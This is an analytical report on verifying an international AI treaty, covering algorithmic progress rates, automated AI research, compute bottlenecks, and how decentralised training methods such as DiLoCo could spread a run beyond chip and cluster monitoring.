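All five developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Missing chips are hard to recover, but they still exist somewhere and an inspector can count them. Barnett classes a successful attack on chip monitoring as reversible. If that is right, a flaw in a guarantee processor would do less lasting harm than the publication of a much cheaper way to train.

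Barnett also describes which developments could cause others. Eight could lead directly to a catastrophically dangerous model, including distributed training, algorithmic progress and the loss of either kind of chip tracking. Barnett lists a failure to restrict research as the only direct cause of further algorithmic progress, better distributed training and new AI paradigms. On this account, states that control chips but not research are dealing with the effects of these three developments and leaving their cause in place.

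These classifications are one author's judgements, and Barnett helped to write the treaty whose rules they assume, so the two works are better read as one position than as two independent assessments. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could begin a dangerous chain of further AI development. Barnett argues that this uncertainty calls for caution, because governments might recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

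For now, Barnett recommends steps short of a halt. Governments would locate AI chips, keep chip-making concentrated, fund research on monitoring, require developers to report what their models can do, and begin talks between the United States and China. They would also encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. Barnett expects these steps to cost relatively little and to make a later halt possible.

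Sceptics think that adding research to the agreement makes its political problem worse. States that refuse to open their data centres are unlikely to open their laboratories, and Barnett agrees that classified research programmes would be hard to rule out. But Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties on nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. Leaders would probably not accept the equivalent for AI today, but they might if they thought the alternative was a race to catastrophe. This argument depends on leaders fearing catastrophe, a fear the Internet Governance Project does not share.

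People who would regulate only the most advanced AI, as the frontier moves, have less reason to accept the drawbacks of a halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry, give up the American lead and risk exposing sensitive information. They also accept that it would create some openings for authoritarian control, though they believe it would create fewer than the current course. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends largely on how likely it seems that frontier development can be supervised safely.

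### The questions that divide them

The speed of algorithmic progress matters most to anyone who wants a fixed limit. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The draft treaty's ban and its monitoring threshold differ by a factor of 100. Better methods would close that gap in a little over four years at the slowest rate and just over one year at the fastest. Governments might keep up with the slowest rate for a while by lowering the threshold, but at the fastest, the original limit would be obsolete before chip makers had finished developing the first on-chip checks, even on the shortest estimate that Ansari cites. Rapid progress is less of a problem for Aarne and Petrie, as long as the developers with the most chips stay ahead and the defences arrive in time.

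Whether distributed training on scattered chips can do enough to be dangerous matters more than whether it can match the best data centres. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead, which may satisfy someone who wants to supervise the frontier. But Barnett worries about a single forbidden run spread across clusters that are each small enough to be legal. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Reducing the permitted size would mean inspecting many more people, and a competent developer might disguise the traffic.

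Another disagreement concerns what a monitor can recognise. The FlexHEG designers admit that their device could not tell whether someone searching for flaws in a computer system meant to repair them or exploit them, because the computation is the same. AI research raises a similar difficulty, since an AI system designing a better training method and one writing ordinary software both look like inference. Barnett would have inspectors either detect forbidden work or confirm that the chips run only approved models. If the dangerous work needed a lot of inference, it might have to take place in large data centres that inspectors already visited. Otherwise, they would have to visit many more places.

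The supply of chips could settle the argument either way. Barnett expects new production to be much easier to track than chips already sold, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Ansari cites one assessment that puts China's chipmaking generations behind in key areas and another that describes Chinese chips approaching recent Western designs. Barnett wants export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep production concentrated, but Ansari cites a game-theoretic study in which excessively strict controls led the rival state to develop its own technology faster.

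Finally, the checks would take time to build and defend against attack. Advocates of an early halt want an agreement before AI can automate research, but an agreement signed soon could not rely on mature on-chip checks. Waiting for the checks to mature would give researchers several more years to undermine them. If states could not wait and did not trust the monitors they had, their one crude option would be to disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the power was off, as Barnett points out. That requires no new technology, but it would shut down the existing AI services that the draft treaty is meant to preserve.

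## How fast automated research lowers the computing power a capability needs

The range of 3 to 60 that Barnett cites comes from studies that covered different periods and did not all measure the same thing, but they share a definition of the yearly factor of algorithmic progress. If one developer trains a model to a certain test score with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later another developer reaches the same score with 10^24 FLOP, training has become ten times as efficient, so the factor is 10. Despite its name, the factor also includes the effect of improvements in training data.

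### Why the estimates differ

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to results from hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of more computation from the effect of better methods. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. But the paper covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the progress since then has come in post-training, the later stages in which developers train a model to follow instructions and to reason at length before it answers.

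The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of the treaty, used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. Scher averaged each model's scores on ten benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and chose about a dozen levels of that average. For each level, Scher fitted a line over time to the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least computation. The slope of the line gives the factor by which the computation needed fell each year. The median factor was 16, and an average that gave more weight to levels with more data was about 60. Scher's best guess, which also takes other studies into account, is 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

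For example, the Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with about a tenth of the computation it had used for Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and the newer model performed better. At that pace, the training computation needed would fall by a factor of about 40 in a year. However, the newer model writes much longer answers, so each use offsets some of the computation saved in training.

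Scher's slopes for single score levels ran from 2 to about 30,000, and one critic thought this spread suggested the method was unreliable. The critic first blamed Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had supposedly used vast computation to make up for inefficient methods, making the models easy to beat with less. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections still stand. Developers may tune newer models to the tests, and the method ignores the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer. Even so, the critic expected the computation needed for one score to fall about 13-fold over the next year, against Scher's 20-fold, so they disagreed more about the method than about the size of the effect.

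*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and another group of colleagues, puts scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. Multiplying the training computation by ten adds about 0.39 units on that scale, and better methods add about 0.30 units a year. A year of better methods therefore raises scores about as much as multiplying the computation by 6. The weak point is the 0.39, which is based on 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. Ho and colleagues' estimates of this factor ranged from 1 to 50, depending on which generation they used. When they followed only the models with the most efficient methods at each date, their central estimate rose to 9.

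*The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026), a later review of this literature, gives a best guess of 10 and an 80% range of 2 to 50. Ho, who works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, and correcting this might make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives 2 to 6, from a 2024 study.

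The most useful distinction for a treaty is Scher's, between catching up and advancing the frontier. Catching up means reaching, with less computation, an ability that some model already has. It tends to be quicker, because developers know that the goal is attainable and can distil a strong model into a smaller one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% of the computation. Developers cannot copy an ability that no model has, so the factors of 16 and 60 describe how quickly the computation needed would fall for abilities that exist when a treaty is signed. The draft treaty is mainly about abilities that do not exist yet. The lower estimates are probably the better guide to those, provided that states sign before anyone has built a dangerous model to copy.

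### Gains that appear only in large training runs

Most of these estimates assume that a better method reduces computation by the same factor for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the improvements that mattered most.

They began with a small, modern Transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. They replaced its parts one at a time with older versions and measured how much more computation the model then needed to perform as well. Most changes made a difference of less than a factor of 2, and all of them together made a difference of less than a factor of 10. Combining the changes had a smaller effect than multiplying their separate effects would suggest, a factor of 7.9 rather than 21.7.

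Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older type of network that it began to displace in 2017. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the trend gives 77-fold for the larger runs of 2017 and several hundredfold at the scale of 2023. They found one other change whose advantage grew with scale, a new rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct.

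The computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. So some of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas may have come from a few old ideas that help more in larger runs. Anyone who kept training at the same small scale would have seen much less progress. Gundlach and colleagues think methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade at 10^16 FLOP, while chips improved about 32-fold.

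Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this to the draft treaty in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. On Gundlach and colleagues' projections for 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose training runs kept growing, but only every 13 months for a developer held at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training would last longer than the drafters assumed when they used a factor of 3, and that this weakens the case for also banning research. An agreement that lets training runs grow but tries to suppress new methods would be harder to sustain. At a large enough scale, even a clumsy version of the Transformer beats a well-made LSTM, so researchers would almost certainly notice it.

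This is encouraging for supporters of a fixed cap, but the evidence is thin. The draft's ban is at 10^24 FLOP, a million times above the level in Forethought's comparison, and most of the progress at that lower level came from a single invention, the Transformer. Ho points out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions about runs of 10^23 are extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues took their figures for better data from other studies, and Ho suspects that data accounts for a large share of recent progress. Forethought also mentions a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs and harmed large ones. If many improvements are like that, a cap on training would offer less protection than the history of the Transformer suggests.

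### How long a threshold lasts

A simple formula turns the yearly factor into the time before a capability slips under a threshold:

T = ln(C0/C*) / ln(g)

C0 is the computation that the capability needs now, C* is the threshold, and g is the factor by which the computation needed falls each year. T, the time in years, is the number of times C0 has to be divided by g to reach C*. If a model needs 10^26 FLOP today and the draft treaty's ban starts at 10^24, the ratio of C0 to C* is 100, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. Dividing that by 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3, shows that at g = 3 the computation needed falls to the ban's threshold in 4.2 years. It takes 2 years at g = 10 and 1.1 years at g = 60.

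If automation makes research *a* times as fast, each calendar year brings *a* years' worth of progress, and the yearly factor becomes *g^a*. Since ln(*g^a*) equals *a* × ln(*g*), the time *T* is divided by *a*.

| Yearly factor without automation | Research at today's pace | At twice the pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 5 months |
| 10 | 2 years | 1 year | 10 weeks |
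| 60 | 1.1 years | 7 months | 6 weeks |

Using the highest estimate of g instead of the lowest shortens T as much as making research 3.7 times as fast. So for a treaty, uncertainty about how fast methods already improve matters about as much as whether automation will quadruple that pace.

The formula assumes that g stays constant as the computation shrinks, and Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to doubt this assumption. With the 13-month doubling time that Forethought calculates for small runs, the hundredfold fall would take about seven years. The formula also leaves out what a model gains by working longer on each question.

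### How much of the research AI does now

Companies that build AI have published the most direct measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, September 2026) estimates the share of the company's research and development that its model Claude led, with people supervising at a high level. That share rose from about 1% early in the year to 26% in August. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it does not measure how much of the company's progress came from the work Claude led.

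Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without help. OpenAI has said that they help train, evaluate and secure its future models, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

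Neither company's account shows whether AI can invent a better way to train AI, which is the part of research that lowers a threshold. A long-running experiment at Anthropic comes closer to testing this by setting the task of speeding up a model's training. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says the company's models now clearly outperform people who have the same limited time. However, speeding up training is a narrower task than inventing a new method.

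AI can also take a small project from idea to paper. Chan and colleagues describe an early trial in which an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference.

The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on an open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers achieved 23%, with five to seven days each. AI's research judgement also seems to be improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of what to do next matched the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' scores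 on a benchmark for reproducing published results rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

None of these numbers is the *a* in the formula. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The amount of code AI writes is an even worse guide. AI systems wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, but METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests that AI code may be more than twice as wordy as a person's. Much of it may also be code nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as normal code. A measure based on effort shows a smaller share. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026,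 compared with 2% a year before.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster overall but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's own tests show its recent models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August. At the leading companies, *a* is probably between 1 and 2 and rising.

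### What full automation could do

Chan and colleagues try to calculate how much faster research could get. They assume that AI does all the research, so every improvement in AI also enlarges or improves the research workforce.

Whether this makes progress accelerate depends on the returns to research effort, or r. If doubling all the research done so far also doubles the efficiency of AI, r is 1. Progress is steady when r is 1, accelerates when r is higher, and slows when r is lower, because good ideas then become harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Central estimates of r from historical data in three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9.

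With the averages from those data, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a first doubling of 4.5 months and find that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. At the same rates, the capability that needs 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^24 after about 16 months, instead of 30 months at a steady pace. The first tenfold fall would take 11 months and the second less than five, so governments in a treaty that scheduled their next meeting based on the pace of the first fall would meet too late.

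The calculation leaves out every other obstacle, and the value of r is very uncertain. For one of the three areas, the 90% range runs from 0.4 to 2.7. The estimates are also probably biased, because the data come from years when researchers had more and more chips, so some of the progress credited to their efforts may have come from the chips. Ho thinks earlier studies of r erred in both directions, because they used too low a figure for algorithmic progress but ignored the gains that depend on scale. On balance, Ho thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than before, but still gives roughly a 15% chance that methods will improve 100,000-fold in a single year.

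### Whether scarce chips would cap the speed-up

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and automating the researchers does not produce more chips. Estimates of how much this matters vary widely. METR's note guesses that overall progress would double once AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about 5, and reads a statement by Anthropic as implying about 40. (Redwood Research is a laboratory that works on AI safety, and Mythos is one of Anthropic's models.)

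These guesses lead to very different deadlines. Suppose the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of the researchers' speed, and AI makes researchers ten times as fast. Progress would then be 3.6 times as fast on METR's figure, 2.7 times on Redwood's and 1.5 times on Anthropic's. At g = 10, the two years before the computing power a capability needs falls below the ban's limit would shrink to 7, 9 and 16 months respectively.

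A fixed power also implies that faster researchers always help, however few chips they have. Economists often use a more general formula, which allows for a ceiling:

R = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the pace of research, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour (human or AI), and w is the weight of computing. The exponent ρ measures how easily labour can replace computing. K and L are both set to 1 today, so R is also 1. When ρ is positive, enough labour makes up for any shortage of chips, and R can grow without limit. When ρ is negative and K stays at 1, R can never exceed w^(1/ρ), no matter how many AI researchers there are. With w at one half, that ceiling is 2 for ρ = −1, about 6 for ρ = −0.4 and 32 for ρ = −0.2. With a modest error in the estimate of ρ, a treaty threshold expected to erode twice as fast as it would at today's pace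 could instead erode in a few weeks.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, fitted this kind of formula to data from four leading AI companies and got opposite results depending on how they defined K. When K was all the computing used in research, labour and computing appeared to be substitutes, so there was no ceiling. When K took account of the size of the leading models, on the theory that a useful experiment has to be reasonably close to that size, the two appeared to be complements, so a lack of chips would stop the acceleration. Chan and colleagues note that more efficient methods would not remove this limit by themselves, because they reduce the computing needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion.

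Tom Davidson of Forethought had argued earlier in 2025 that any ceiling probably lies well above today's pace. The usual estimates of ρ come from ordinary industries where the mix of labour and equipment changed only moderately, and Davidson doubts that they apply to an enormous workforce of AI researchers. Such a workforce could choose its experiments better, run them on smaller models and stop the hopeless ones early. Chan's paper, which Davidson co-wrote, adds that some advances need no experiments.

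The two sides disagree about how well small experiments predict large ones. Those who expect a ceiling can point to the Transformer, whose advantage looked modest in small runs. Engineers at AI companies also report that many ideas work at small scale and then fail in larger models. On the other side, researchers already extrapolate from very small runs with some success, and better AI researchers might learn to do it more reliably. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress with limited chips, since its developers trained it in about 2.8 million chip-hours while under American export controls. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) concludes that nobody has publicly established how far computing power limits frontier research.

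The ceiling in Whitfill and Wu's second version appears because the leading models keep growing, so each realistic test needs more chips. Under a treaty ban at 10^24 FLOP, someone trying to evade the ban would only need methods that work at 10^24. A full-scale test at that size takes a hundredth of the computation of one at 10^26, so the same chips could run a hundred times as many. A shortage of chips would therefore limit research into training with less computation less than it limits research at the frontier, unless inspectors also control the experiments.

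### What this means for a treaty threshold

If scarce chips hold research back, an agreement that limits chips also slows the progress that would undermine it. States could then start with a cap on training and revise it every year or so. If labour can replace chips, AI systems running on permitted hardware could keep finding better methods, and only restrictions on research would slow that progress. A middle case is quite possible. According to Scher, about half of the innovations in two recent models took fewer than eight H100s to develop, though confirming that they worked at full scale took more chips.

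In any of these cases, a threshold has to fall by the factor g^a each year to keep the same capability out of reach. Starting from the draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP, the schedule would look like this:

| Time after signing | Efficiency doubles every 13 months | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | Tenfold a year, with research at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 10^22 |
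| 2 years | 3 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 10^20 |
| 3 years | 1.5 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^22 | 10^21 | 10^18 |

Under the first two schedules, states could maintain a ban for several years. Under the last, two years of progress would reduce the computing power the capability needs to what a single H100 can supply in a little over a day.

States could write the schedule into the treaty, so that the threshold falls automatically unless they agree to stop it. They would avoid a new negotiation each time but would have to guess the rate in advance. If they planned for a threefold fall each year and methods improved tenfold, then after two years the largest permitted run would achieve what took about 10^25 FLOP at signing, ten times the original limit. If they planned for a tenfold fall and methods improved threefold, the treaty would by then ban runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP that were no more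 dangerous than those it originally allowed. The draft instead lets its technical body decide when to lower thresholds, with immediate effect for 30 days. At a tenfold yearly rate, methods improve by about 20% in that time, so the emergency power is quick enough. Getting the leading states to confirm one reduction after another would be harder.

Each reduction in the limits would also affect more people whose work has nothing to do with dangerous AI. If the draft's limits all fell a hundredfold, developers would need approval for anything above 10^20 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of training datasets that used runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors would have to approve ordinary academic studies of this kind. The limit on further training of existing models would drop to 10^21 FLOP, which one H100 reaches in about twelve days. A hospital adapting a model to its own records,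 or a company adapting one to a rare language, could exceed it. States could exempt narrow uses such as medical imaging, but inspectors would then have to check each run's purpose as well as its size.

The permitted size of an undeclared cluster would have to shrink too. In two years, sixteen H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP and a single H100 can reach a sixteenth of that. Once the threshold has fallen to a sixteenth of its original level, a rule that keeps the original safety margin would cover every H100 in the world. This would take about four years if efficiency doubles every 13 months, two and a half years if it grows threefold a year, 14 months if it grows tenfold a year, and seven months if automation then doubled the pace. Cheaper hardware would add to the difficulty, because more people could afford a cluster of any given power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation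 a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year.

For those who would supervise only the frontier, T is the time societies have to prepare before developers with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power catch up. The catch-up rates apply here, and they leave 20 months at a factor of 16 a year and 13 months at a factor of 60. Research at ten times the pace would cut this to between six and nine weeks. AI could help repair software in that time, but it would help much less with physical preparations, such as manufacturing and administering a vaccine.

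## Whether training can be spread over chips outside the checks

Better methods can shrink a training run until it fits on hardware that no inspector sees, but a developer might also keep the run at full size and divide it among many places. Kryś and colleagues warn that policy debates often confuse distributed training by one organisation, such as OpenAI's for its model GPT-4.5, with decentralised training by many independent parties. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used decentralised training for INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, on chips on different continents. Nobody had achieved full decentralisation, with no coordinator, when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025. Prime Intellect, for instance, chose who could take part.

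Companies spread training over several sites mainly because they struggle to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run, which would use more power than some American states, spread over 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. Nvidia has tested a smaller version with two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus wherever they can get the power.

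Inspectors could detect a run like that, because even the smallest of its 23 sites would draw 300 megawatts, which is too much to hide. Runs that need neither dedicated fibre nor large sites are harder to detect.

### Why training normally needs fast links

In conventional training, the copies of the model have to combine their adjustments after each batch of examples before any can start the next. The chips exchange these adjustments several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Each exchange is as large as the model, because every parameter has its own adjustment.

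Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. At 32 bits per parameter and an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take about eight days. Training the model took roughly 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

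### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. It lets the copies drift apart for a while before bringing them back together:

1. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a number of steps, H, adjusting the weights after each batch as usual.
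3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The differences sum up everything its copy learned in those H steps.
4. The sites average their differences.
5. They apply the average to the shared model, and everyone begins the next round from the result.

For M sites, the update is:

θ_new = θ_old − α × (1/M) × Σ(θ_old − θ_m)

Here θ_old is the shared model at the start of the round, θ_m is the copy at site m after its H steps, and α controls how far the shared model moves. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and two sites end the round with 0.44 and 0.48. The differences are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04. If α is 1, the new shared weight is 0.46, the plain average of the two copies. DiLoCo also carries forward some of the movement from earlier rounds, and Douillard and colleagues found that this produced much better models than plain averaging.

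The saving comes from the second step, because sites that exchange data once every 100 training steps send a hundredth as much as sites that exchange it after every step. The table gives the average upload speed a site would need to keep up, assuming 20-second training steps and a model with 10 billion parameters at 32 bits each (320 gigabits per exchange).

| Local steps per exchange (H) | Exchanges in 100,000 steps | Upload speed needed | With 146-fold compression |
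|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 16 gigabits a second | 110 megabits a second |
| 30 | 3,333 | 533 megabits a second | 3.7 megabits a second |
| 100 | 1,000 | 160 megabits a second | 1.1 megabits a second |
| 500 | 200 | 32 megabits a second | 0.2 megabits a second |

The first DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used the compression in the last column for the largest decentralised run so far. Out of every 4,096 differences, a site sends only the 64 largest. Each takes 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, so the site sends 896 bits instead of 131,072. It keeps what it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's differences, so a small but persistent adjustment eventually grows large enough to be sent.

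### The record so far

INTELLECT-1 ran on up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. The machines trained alone for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent more than eight minutes exchanging updates, so they were computing 82% of the time. Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues released in March 2026, has seven times as many parameters. Its participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5% of the time.

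Anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B without approval. A program called a validator scored the submissions, testing a sample in each round to see whether they reduced the model's error. A blockchain handled registration and rewards. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with about 17 in an average round. Each was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are about twice as fast as H100s, so they weren't hobbyists with home computers.

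Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 66% for Llama 2 and 33% for INTELLECT-1, though it did worse than Llama 2 on some tests of common sense. Llama 2 trained on nearly twice as much text, but Covenant-72B may have had better data, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for such differences. Prime Intellect had hoped for a model on the level of OpenAI's o3, a far stronger system, by the end of 2025.

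Google has developed DiLoCo for a different reason, to cope with frequent breakdowns in large clusters. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Douillard and a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, the sites no longer wait for one another. A central server collects pieces of the model from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the updated pieces. If a site fails, the others carry on, and the failed site catches up when it returns. The team simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips that each broke down about once a year. Eight independent groups of chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can drop its broken parts. The resulting models scored about as well as conventionally trained ones.

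*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a run in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing internet connections between data centres can supply. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. The method can also combine chips of different generations that run at different speeds.

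A later run used much less powerful hardware, mostly consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributors trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, in 40 days. Such cards have too little memory for a full copy of a large model, so each contributor held one part and passed intermediate results to the next. Compressing those results about a hundredfold made this possible over the internet.

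A common rule of thumb for estimating the size of these runs is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. For comparison, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a conventional run on donated chips. The model trains on 18 trillion tokens, with only 23 billion of its parameters active for any one token.

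| Run | Type | Training computation | Compared with the draft treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Decentralised | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 6% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Decentralised | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 48% |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | Decentralised, mostly consumer cards | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 3% |
| Open Athena's model (begun in 2026) | Conventional | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 times |
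| Grok 4 (2025) | Conventional | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 500 times |

xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in 2025, used about a thousand times as much computation as Covenant-72B. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they now use several thousand times as much.

### How far decentralised training could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. But Covenant-72B, which came some 15 months after INTELLECT-1, used only eight times as much computation, a growth rate of about fivefold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but decentralised training seems recently to have only kept pace with the frontier.

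Epoch AI doubts that internet speeds will limit these runs soon, since developers have not yet combined all the known ways of saving traffic. It expects them to have more trouble gathering the chips. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, performed 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. Over 100 days, that would come to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy enough AI computing for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. These comparisons suggest that decentralised training networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

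That is reassuring if the goal is to supervise only the frontier. It is less reassuring for a fixed limit, because even the Folding@home figure is 20 times the threshold of the draft treaty's ban. Algorithmic progress adds to the problem. If methods become ten times more efficient each year, then in about two years and four months a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need no more compute than Covenant-72B used.

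### What spreading a run costs

When copies of a model train separately, they learn different things, and averaging two good models can produce one that is worse than either. This loss in quality grows with the number of copies. According to Epoch AI, training at eight sites instead of one has about the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times the computation of a centralised one. That is a long extrapolation, and the loss seems to be smaller for larger models. *SPICE* (November 2026) reduces the loss by having each participant send fewer numbers to more of the others.

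Memory is also a limit, because DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, so small sites can train only fairly small models. A developer with many such sites can train a small model on more data, but each additional token improves it less. Splitting the model between sites, as Pluralis did, removes this limit, but the sites then have to exchange intermediate results throughout each training step, and compressing those results also reduces quality.

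So a developer who spreads a run over many small sites needs more chips in total than one who uses a single data centre.

The later stages of training are easier to spread. To teach a model to reason, developers have it attempt many problems and reinforce the successful attempts. Each site can produce attempts by itself, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. For INTELLECT-2, a 2025 model that Prime Intellect trained this way, the machines producing attempts did four times as much computation as those adjusting the weights. The draft treaty's lowest threshold for a ban, 10^23 FLOP, applies to further training of existing models, which is where spreading works best. The evidence on quality is mixed. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to spreading, and Prime Intellect trained its successor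 in a centralised cluster.

### What this does to each check

Spreading training across sites weakens rules about cluster size the most. The draft treaty covers distant chips that work together over a network, but inspectors would have to discover that they were doing so. The draft's other two tests are easier to apply but no longer sufficient. One is whether chips share a building, which chips in different cities do not. The other is whether machines are linked at 25 gigabits a second or more, but Google's training across four regions needed links of at most 5 gigabits a second.

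Compute accounting still works if inspectors combine their results. If they can explain 95% of a month's work at a data centre with 1,000 H100s, the remaining 36,000 chip-hours are far too few for a banned run, which takes about 280,000. But eight such data centres have 288,000 unexplained chip-hours between them, enough for a banned run, and inspectors who assessed each one separately would clear all eight. Kryś and colleagues point out that cloud companies would also have to share information to notice a run divided among them.

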